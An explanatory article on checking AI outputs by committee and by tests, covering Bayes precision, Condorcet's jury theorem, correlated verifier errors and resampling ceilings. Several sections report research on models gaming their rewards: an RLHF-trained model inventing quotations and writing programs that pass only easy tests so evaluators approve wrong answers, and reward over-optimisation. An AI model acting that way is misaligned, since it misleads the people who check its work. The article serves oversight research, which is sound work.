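# Plausible but wrong AI outputs at scale, and the limits of checking them by committee

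## How a committee checks an answer, and what volume does to the result

AI systems write mathematical proofs, research papers, software bug reports and answers to questions, and some of what they write is wrong without looking wrong. A false proof can use the same notation as a correct one and read just as smoothly. An AI system can write a proof in minutes, while an expert may need hours to find the error in it. Journals, software projects and AI companies can therefore receive more material than they have time to check carefully. A common response is to give each item to several reviewers, human or machine, and accept what most of them approve. Whether this works depends on some elementary probability, part of it from the eighteenth century, and on where the errors come from.

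### What a check looks at

The *generator* is the person or AI system that produces the outputs, and the *verifier* is whatever accepts or rejects them. When a teacher marks a pupil's homework, the pupil is the generator and the teacher is the verifier. A verifier can also be a second AI model, a set of automatic tests for a program, or software that checks a proof line by line. A *committee*, or panel, is several verifiers that judge the same output and combine their verdicts by a rule, usually a majority vote.

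In a *plausibility check*, the verifier judges an output only by how convincing it reads, as when a landlord reads a prospective tenant's letter of reference and decides that it sounds sincere. In a *grounded check*, the verifier consults something outside the output, as when the landlord looks up the employer's number and phones. Whoever wrote the letter controls everything the landlord can notice by reading it, but doesn't control who answers the phone, as long as the number didn't come from the letter.

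Grounded checks are not always practical. Some false claims are easy to catch because they conflict with arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification. But as *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out, detecting others takes essentially the same expertise as getting the answer right.

### Three sources of convincing errors

A *convincing error* is a wrong output that a typical verifier is more likely to accept than reject. Three different processes produce these errors.

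One is deliberate fabrication. A forged letter convinces a landlord because the forger understands what landlords hope to receive and writes it to match.

Selection can put convincing wrong answers in front of a reader even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a generator makes random mistakes, and one wrong output in a hundred happens to look right to a typical reader. A batch of a hundred wrong outputs then contains at least one such case with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, and a batch of five hundred contains one with probability above 99%. If somebody keeps only the best-looking output from each batch, the reader regularly sees these one-in-a-hundred cases. Many systems routinely select outputs this way, generating a number of candidates and submitting the one with the highest verifier score, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes. The procedure helps on problems where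 the generator is often right, because the best-looking candidate is then usually right, but it causes trouble on problems where right answers are rare.

Training on approval turns this one-off effect into a lasting tendency. Developers train many AI models by having a verifier score their outputs, then adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An output gets the same score whether it is right or only seems right, so the model can learn to produce either kind. Whichever it learns then appears in its first draft, with no need to search through hundreds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers in this kind of training, reports that shortcuts as crude as single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% when Llama-3-70B was the judge, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

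### The precision of acceptance

A verifier's *true acceptance rate*, τ, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of submissions that are correct is p. Someone who has to rely on the accepted outputs mostly wants to know their *precision*, the share of them that are correct.

The formula takes two lines. Of N submissions, pN are correct and the verifier accepts τpN of them; (1 − p)N are wrong and it accepts f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances gives

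$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a version that is easier to use mentally, in which acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by τ/f. Precision depends on both the generator and the verifier, while τ and f describe only the verifier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes this distinction and shows that precision is also the limit for a system that resamples until its verifier accepts an output.

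For example, a verifier might have τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, which are reasonable values for a careful person. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether long AI outputs met specific written requirements, and scored their judgments by balanced accuracy, roughly the average of τ and 1 − f. People scored 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on records of AI coding work. The example verifier would score 90%.

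If 50 correct and 50 wrong submissions arrive, the verifier accepts 45 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 90%. If another 950 wrong submissions arrive and its error rates stay the same, it accepts 45 correct and 100 wrong submissions in total, and its precision falls to 31%.

| Submissions | Verifiers | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
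| 50 correct, 50 wrong | one | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 50 correct, 1,000 wrong | one | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 50 correct, 1,000 wrong | majority of three, independent | 48.6 | 28 | 63% |
| 50 correct, 1,000 wrong | majority of seven, independent | 49.9 | 2.7 | 95% |
| 50 correct, 1,000 wrong | three that always err together | 45 | 100 | 31% |

With three independent verifiers, all three accept a correct submission with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority accepts it with probability τ = 0.972. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the probability that the majority accepts an incorrect submission, f = 0.028. If the three always err together, the second and third verdicts repeat the first, so the committee is no more accurate than one verifier but needs three times as many checks.

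Before checking, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 20. Reaching 90% precision, or odds of 9 to 1, requires τ/f = 180, where τ and f are the rates at which the committee accepts correct and wrong answers. One verifier of this quality gives a ratio of 9, a majority vote of three independent verifiers gives about 35, and a majority vote of seven gives about 366.

Because wrong submissions vastly outnumber right ones in a flood, f does most of the damage. *Checking the Checkers* gives figures for two automatic verifiers of mathematical answers that show how much. A general-purpose language model had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and rejected 16.2% of right answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained specifically to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected a remarkable 39.2% of right ones. Put through the flood above, the general model would yield a precision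 of about 11% and the fussy one about 60%. (The 2.0% comes from wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting right ones, so it may flatter the verifier.)

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) argues for putting precision first, because a verifier can miss some correct answers when a machine has produced many candidates for the same problem. The same strictness is harder to justify at a journal, where rejecting a correct paper harms its author.

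### Condorcet's theorem

The improvement from one verifier to three and then seven is an instance of a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge independently has the same probability c, greater than one half, of being right. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of judges and approaches 1. *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where the bias shows more reliably as the number of tosses grows. With c = 0.6, a majority of three judges is right 65% of the time, of nine judges 73%, and of 101 judges about 98%.

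Independence is necessary because a repeated verdict adds no information, as the last row of the table shows. It is also hard to achieve, since judges who never speak to each other can still share causes of error. Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples include the same witness reports, concepts and methods, and even the same heat and noise in the room. AI judges share a good deal of training text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the majority in one panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, where independence would have given about 94%.

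The other condition, competence, is necessary because a judge can also be wrong more often than right. If each judge is right with probability c = 0.4, the majority is right 35% of the time with three judges, 27% with nine, and about 2% with a hundred and one. Independence then speeds up the convergence on the wrong answer.

A committee that accepts or rejects outputs needs verifiers that are competent on both correct outputs (τ above one half) and wrong ones (f below one half). An average accuracy better than chance can hide a failure on one of the two. On an even mix of correct and wrong submissions, a lenient verifier with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.6 gives the right verdict 67.5% of the time, with a precision of 61%. A majority vote of nine such verifiers, all independent, accepts nearly every correct submission but also 73% of the wrong ones, so precision falls to 58%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*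 gives the general condition, which is that voting lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

### What a convincing error does to the vote

So far, every wrong submission has had the same one-in-ten chance of getting past a verifier, but some real errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose 900 of the thousand wrong submissions are clumsy and 100 are convincing, and a verifier accepts about 20 of the clumsy ones and each convincing one with probability 0.8. It still accepts about 100 wrong submissions, so f is still 0.1, and an auditor who measured only the overall f would see no change.

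Seven verifiers who vote independently on each item now reject essentially all the clumsy submissions but accept about 97 of the 100 convincing wrong ones. Precision falls to 34%, from 95% in the uniform case. Adding verifiers cannot raise it above about one third, because a very large committee accepts essentially all of the 50 correct submissions and the 100 convincing wrong ones. Each convincing error becomes less likely to be caught as the committee grows. One verifier has a 20% chance of catching it, a majority of three has 10%, and a majority of seven has 3%.

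These verifiers vote independently on each item, as Condorcet's theorem requires, although their errors would be correlated when measured over the whole pile. The vote fails because the verifiers are not competent on that item, meaning that they are not more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a trial with "seemingly honest but lying witnesses", where judges who are right in general are more often wrong than right. They also give a more realistic theorem. If judges are competent more often than they are incompetent, with some symmetry conditions on by how much, larger groups still do better, but their reliability tends to a limit below certainty. That limit is the probability that the facts of the case point the right way, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

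There is some experimental evidence of this in AI judges. Peng and colleagues asked six models to judge the same items up to nine times each and took majority votes. On the coding records, five of the six scored higher with nine votes than with one, by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points. Compared with a single vote, the sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6 points higher with three votes but 3.6 points lower with nine. On the 19.8% of items that this model usually got wrong, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is true by construction, because they had used the same nine runs to select those items. The fall in the overall score doesn't depend on that selection, and it fits the pattern that *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) had derived for mixtures of easy and hard questions, where extra votes first raise accuracy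 and then lower it.

Votes over answers behave the same way as votes over verdicts. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking the most common answer made a correct result less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions. So a flat or rising average can hide many questions on which voting does harm. These are weak models on hard questions, so the exact shares shouldn't carry over to stronger ones.

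An error that fools one reader may not fool another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and reports that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the same test, a majority vote was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading judge models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. A committee of different models can therefore outvote an error that repeatedly fools one of them, as long as most members recognize it.

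A unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works this out for panels of AI advisers. With five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right in about 98.6% of cases. But if the item is an error convincing enough to fool the panel, we should expect the same unanimity. A grounded check avoids this problem because its result does not depend on how the output reads. It still has a false acceptance rate of its own, since the employer on the phone may be lying.

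### The attention budget

The number of submissions, N, cancelled out of the precision formula. A flood of a thousand submissions with the old mix of right and wrong would leave precision at 90%, provided τ and f stayed where they were. They probably won't, because careful reading takes time. With H hours of attention, N submissions and k reviewers for each, every reading gets

$$\frac{H}{kN}\ \text{hours.}$$

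A group with 100 hours and 100 submissions can give each one an hour with a single reviewer. If 1,050 submissions arrive and the group responds by appointing three reviewers for each, the extra submissions and extra reviewers together reduce each reading to 1.9 minutes. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours for their 2,458 human labels, with two independent labels per item and a further look at disagreements. That is at most about six minutes per reading, and the task was fairly narrow: deciding whether an output met one stated requirement.

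Dividing one reviewer's time among a committee can make the verdict less accurate. Suppose that one careful reviewer has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and that a reviewer with a third of the time has τ = 0.8 and f = 0.2. A majority of three hurried reviewers, if independent, then has τ = 0.896 and f = 0.104, which is slightly worse than the careful reviewer alone for the same total hours. Any shared errors make the committee worse still. If hurrying reduces accuracy by less than this, and the errors are independent, the committee does better than the single reviewer.

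Good measurements of that trade-off are scarce, but Peng and colleagues came close to measuring it when they asked AI judges to check several requirements at once instead of one at a time. On the coding records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), every model lost accuracy when it checked four or five requirements together, often by more than ten percentage points. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the effect was small and mixed. Splitting attention seems to reduce accuracy most when the evidence is scattered through a long document. The experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers lose accuracy in the same way.

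A committee can save time by giving a second reading only to submissions that a first reviewer has accepted. In the flood example, the first reviewer passes 145 submissions, so two rounds take 1,195 readings instead of the 3,150 needed for three reviewers to read everything. If every wrong submission is equally likely to get through, precision after the second round is 80%, though the two rounds together reject about ten of the 50 correct submissions. If 100 of the wrong ones are convincing, as above, precision is only 39%. Han (2026) explains the general reason in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a theoretical analysis of answers that must pass several checks in a row. The errors that survive the early checks are those the verifier is least able to detect, so each further check of the same kind contributes less. He recommends changing the source of evidence instead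 of adding checks. The first round leaves more time to do this. If it takes three minutes per submission, nearly 48 of the 100 hours remain for the 145 that passed, or about twenty minutes each, which in some fields is long enough to run the program, look up the source or make a phone call.

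## A model trained on human approval learns to convince

The arithmetic so far treated a verifier's false acceptance rate as fixed, but training the generator on the verifier's verdicts can raise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with human verifiers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found a large effect. A later look at their code makes it much less clear how far the effect applies to ordinary training.

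RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People first rate a sample of outputs. Because human ratings are too slow and expensive for all of training, developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model supplies the scores for the rest of the language model's training. It inherits the raters' blind spots and usually has others.

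### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model saw a question about a long text (about 5,000 tokens on average) and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the second, a model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models had seven billion parameters, small even for 2024.

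Two of the three training runs were for question answering. One used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The third run was for programming, and it rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, and this crude reward matched human verdicts better than true correctness did.

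Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from before training and which from after. The 35 evaluators for question answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text in front of them and three minutes per answer. The ten for programming, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. The evaluators' verdicts changed a good deal after training, though correctness barely changed in any of the three runs.

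| Task and reward | Approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On programming, approval and evaluator error both rose by about 14 points. Correctness stayed flat, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, error rose much more than approval did, so the evaluators must also have rejected more of the correct answers than before.

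Evaluators used their full three minutes on the question-answering task both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the change. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three runs, which means the change wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

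### What the wrong answers looked like

Before training, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked better. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. In other cases it picked real fragments of the text that seemed to support the wrong answer, which can mislead even an evaluator who looks them up.

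Running a program is a grounded check, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator approved the trained model's, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. Training on the easiest tests seems to have taught the model to pass the kind of easy tests a person writes in ten minutes. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found its code harder to read and relied more on their tests.

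### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran this experiment in order to build on it. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This happened because the code cut each text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the model received it. GPT-4o compared the cut and uncut versions and judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the text.

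So the model usually could not determine the right answer, and the reward model could not reward it for being right, which meant training could improve only how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three runs, the one with the general reward model, using the full texts. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer inputs, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the new model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the missing text, and some other change, perhaps the new model, removed the decline.

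This is a serious problem for the original result, but the re-examination covers only one of three runs and has no human evaluators. It found milder faults in the programming experiment. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which alone could encourage dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming effect.

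Wen's team told them that the information was limited deliberately, because real judges can't read everything either. This is partly right, since reading 5,000 tokens takes perhaps fifteen minutes, and an evaluator with three minutes also relies largely on how an argument sounds. But skimming a text is different from never seeing it, and the original paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the cuts. The experiment is probably best read as showing what happens when the reward measures only plausibility and the generator has little chance of being right. A control run by Wen's team supports this reading. When they rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the false acceptance rate increased far less.

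Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' time limit or compare evaluators of different skill. More time would presumably have helped, since the official answers come from readers without a time limit. The team removed evaluators who agreed blindly or worked carelessly, keeping 35 of the 45 hired for question answering and 10 of the 20 hired for programming, so an unscreened crowd would probably do worse.

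The evidence for newer models is thinner, and nobody seems to have repeated the human half of the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. There is better evidence of flattery in deployed systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and that earlier work had found human raters more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has taught production systems to mislead people, but they attribute those cases to feedback from ordinary users, which they consider importantly different from the ratings of paid annotators.

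### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Picking the best-looking of many random outputs can mislead people even if the model isn't knowingly hiding the truth. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Suppose each output has a true quality Q, and the verifier's score is S = Q + E, where E is the judging error. Let Q and E be independent standard normal variables, meaning bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum then has standard deviation √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages about 3.24, so the top-scoring output has an expected score of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Quality and error enter the score in exactly the same way, so each accounts for half of that lead:

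$$E[Q \mid S = s] = E[E \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

Choosing by score helped a lot here, since the winner is about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. But it looks 4.6 better, because its score also includes 2.3 standard deviations of error in its favour, which nobody added deliberately. RLHF adjusts the model instead of picking one output, but it too rewards quality (Q) and favourable error (E) alike.

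The share of the lead that comes from the judge's error depends on how noisy the judge is. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, it accounts for 80% of the lead. If the two standard deviations are equal, it accounts for half. Averaging the scores of nine judges with independent errors would then reduce that share to a tenth, but if all nine made the same error, it would stay at half.

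### Errors with heavier tails

Normal distributions rarely produce extreme values. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary error, one output in 200 has a feature that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. About five of the 1,000 outputs will have it, and the highest-scoring output will almost always be one of them. Its expected score is now about 11.5, but its expected quality is only about 0.8, because it was in effect selected for quality from about five outputs instead of a thousand.

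Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when outputs are selected for scoring above a threshold, where the score is the sum of quality and an independent error. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They prove that if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with quality, average quality instead returns to that of unselected outputs, because nearly all the extreme scores come from extreme errors.

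Developers usually try to contain such problems by penalising the model for drifting away from its starting point. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed error defeats this penalty as well, because some models can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no drift and no gain in quality. Their result doesn't establish whether training would find such a model. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring, but the researchers think the independence assumption fails in practice.

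There is some experimental evidence that it does. With independent normal errors, quality keeps rising however hard one selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it eventually falls. They used one reward model as a "gold" judge in place of humans, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. The gold score first rose and then declined, which they called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the curve they fitted is

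$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. A developer who sees only the imitation's score would miss both points, because that score can keep going up.

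*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the same formula to them. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of human data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied this amount without finding an explicit law for it.

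### Helping the raters with critiques

The main reply to this problem is that another model can help raters by pointing out what they miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of program code.

A critic trained on human ratings has the same problem as any other generator, since a convincing complaint about a non-existent bug may get a good rating. To address this, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into AI-written code, record what they had done, and then rank critiques of the altered code. The contractors therefore knew of at least one real error that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations.

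Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes per example, so a longer time limit doesn't ensure that reviewers find every bug.

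The team also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second human rater who could read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and some raters may simply have believed it.

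CriticGPT also invents bugs. It did so less often than ordinary ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote reviews about as complete as the critic's own and more complete than those of unaided humans. They included fewer invented problems than the critic but more than unaided humans. Whether training on such assisted ratings produces a better model remains open, because the team considered that experiment too expensive.

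A critic can also reject a wrong answer for a wrong reason, and a count of correct verdicts won't show this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides test sets in which experts have marked the errors, so that researchers can score the verdict and the reason separately.

Help from a model has sometimes made people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, non-experts judged answers from GPT-4 after learning that it was usually but not always right. The paper tested two simple kinds of help, and neither improved accuracy overall, though reading arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. In the paper's second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Checking an answer against outside sources is a weaker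 safeguard when the person checking already expects the answer to be right.

How much an AI assistant helps human raters depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters of that individual accuracy would have reached about 90%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7% alone. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the fact-checker decided the cases where it was confident and human raters decided the other 280, and to 91.3% when those raters also saw the search results and quotations it had found. Showing them its explanation, verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. As raters improved with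 practice, the search results and quotations stopped making a difference, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

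## Programs resampled until they pass their tests

Human raters are slow, and in the programming experiment above a model learned to write incorrect programs that they approved. A test suite, which is a set of inputs with the outputs a correct program should give, runs in seconds, and its result doesn't depend on how the code reads. Developers can therefore have a model generate programs until one passes the tests, which is called *resampling*. The model doesn't change between attempts, because resampling involves no training. Some researchers hoped that a cheap model with enough attempts could match an expensive one.

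*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first clear account of why resampling programs until they pass their tests often fails. Tests check what a program actually does, but a test suite covers only some inputs, so a wrong program can give the right output on all of them. Each extra attempt could produce a correct program, but it could also produce a wrong one that passes.

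### Short tests and long tests

The experiment used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that come with a few tests each. Other researchers had written much larger test suites for the same exercises, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger suites as the standard for correctness, so a false pass was a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. From each model, they collected at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

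One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that picked them out but also cut off anything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Another program, meant to sort number words such as "three" and "one", dropped repeated words.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy only reaches the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a strong model is right more often than that on its first try, the weak model can't catch up. Several of the models couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

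Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The exercises are short and the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are dated. People wrote the tests, whereas a developer with a new problem often has none and may ask a model to write them. Stroebl and colleagues note that this could widen the gap between passing the tests and being correct, but they didn't test it.

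### Why later attempts are worse

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program, because somebody may install it. To account for this harm, the researchers gave each correct submission a reward of 1, each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8, and giving up a 0. They left computing time out of the score. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, and across their settings it was often below ten.

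Later attempts are worse, even though every attempt comes from the same model, because the exercises differ. A model solves the easy ones almost at once, so the exercises that reach a fifth attempt are mostly hard ones. On these it rarely writes a correct program but still has many chances to pass the tests with an incorrect one.

In the paper's simplified model, which uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of exercises are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program on an easy exercise and a 13% chance on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following chances for each attempt, if all earlier ones failed.

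| Attempt | Exercise is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to start. The real curves were less uniform. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false passes rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

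A similar pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges also reviewed accepted answers and reported far fewer errors. Even in the hardest group they reported at most 24%, so a developer who audited the verifier with either judge would have missed at least half of the errors in that group.

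This also matters for training, because developers often train a model on its own accepted answers. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, allowing 16 attempts per problem produced three times as many training examples as allowing two, but the average test score was slightly lower (20.7 against 21.7). They blame lucky guesses, in which broken reasoning reaches the right answer. This explanation fits the human ratings, though the difference in scores is small.

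### The formula for the ceiling

Srinivasan Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for this. Let p now be the chance that a single sample is correct on a given task. The verifier accepts correct samples at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, so a sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The total probability that a sample is accepted, whether correct or wrong, is s = a + f(1 − p).

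Suppose the system submits the first accepted sample and gives up after N. It succeeds on attempt n if the verifier rejected the previous n − 1 samples, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, and the nth sample is correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding these up over N attempts gives a geometric series:

$$S_N = a\left[1 + (1-s) + \dots + (1-s)^{N-1}\right] = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

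Drawing all N samples and then picking an accepted one at random gives the same chance of success as stopping at the first accepted one, because a random pick is equivalent to shuffling the samples and taking the first accepted one.

As N grows, (1 − s)ᴺ shrinks to zero and S_N approaches a/s. This limit is the precision of acceptance from the first section, which doesn't depend on N. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a = 0.18 and s = 0.26, so the ceiling is 69%. On a harder task with p = 0.02 and the same verifier, the ceiling is 16%. The table compares this with *coverage*, the chance that at least one of the N samples is correct.

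| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 65.8% | 18.3% | 11.0% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15.5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 69.2% | 98.2% | 15.5% |

On the harder task, 200 samples almost certainly include a correct one, yet the system submits a wrong one about five times in six.

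The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, and it has to be averaged over tasks of different difficulty. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

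The ceiling on success matters less when few samples are drawn or the verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer. Iyengar shows that, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, false passes reduce success by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the false-pass rate. With ten samples and f = 0.001, the reduction is at most one percentage point. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong answer, f is zero and this ceiling disappears.

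Majority voting over answers has a different, low ceiling. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct makes thousands of attempts at each MATH problem, at least one attempt is correct on 98% of problems, but the most common answer is correct on only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote can never do better than the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. More samples only make it clearer which answer is the most common. Some of the 98% may be luck, since a model with thousands of attempts can sometimes hit a short numerical answer without solving the problem. Even so, the gap is large, and it reflects a failure to recognize right answers the model has already produced.

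One popular way around the ceiling is to add a second model to solve problems the first can't. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have low solve rates on mostly the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Mixing them gained 1.6 points, when it would have gained about 5 if their failures were independent.

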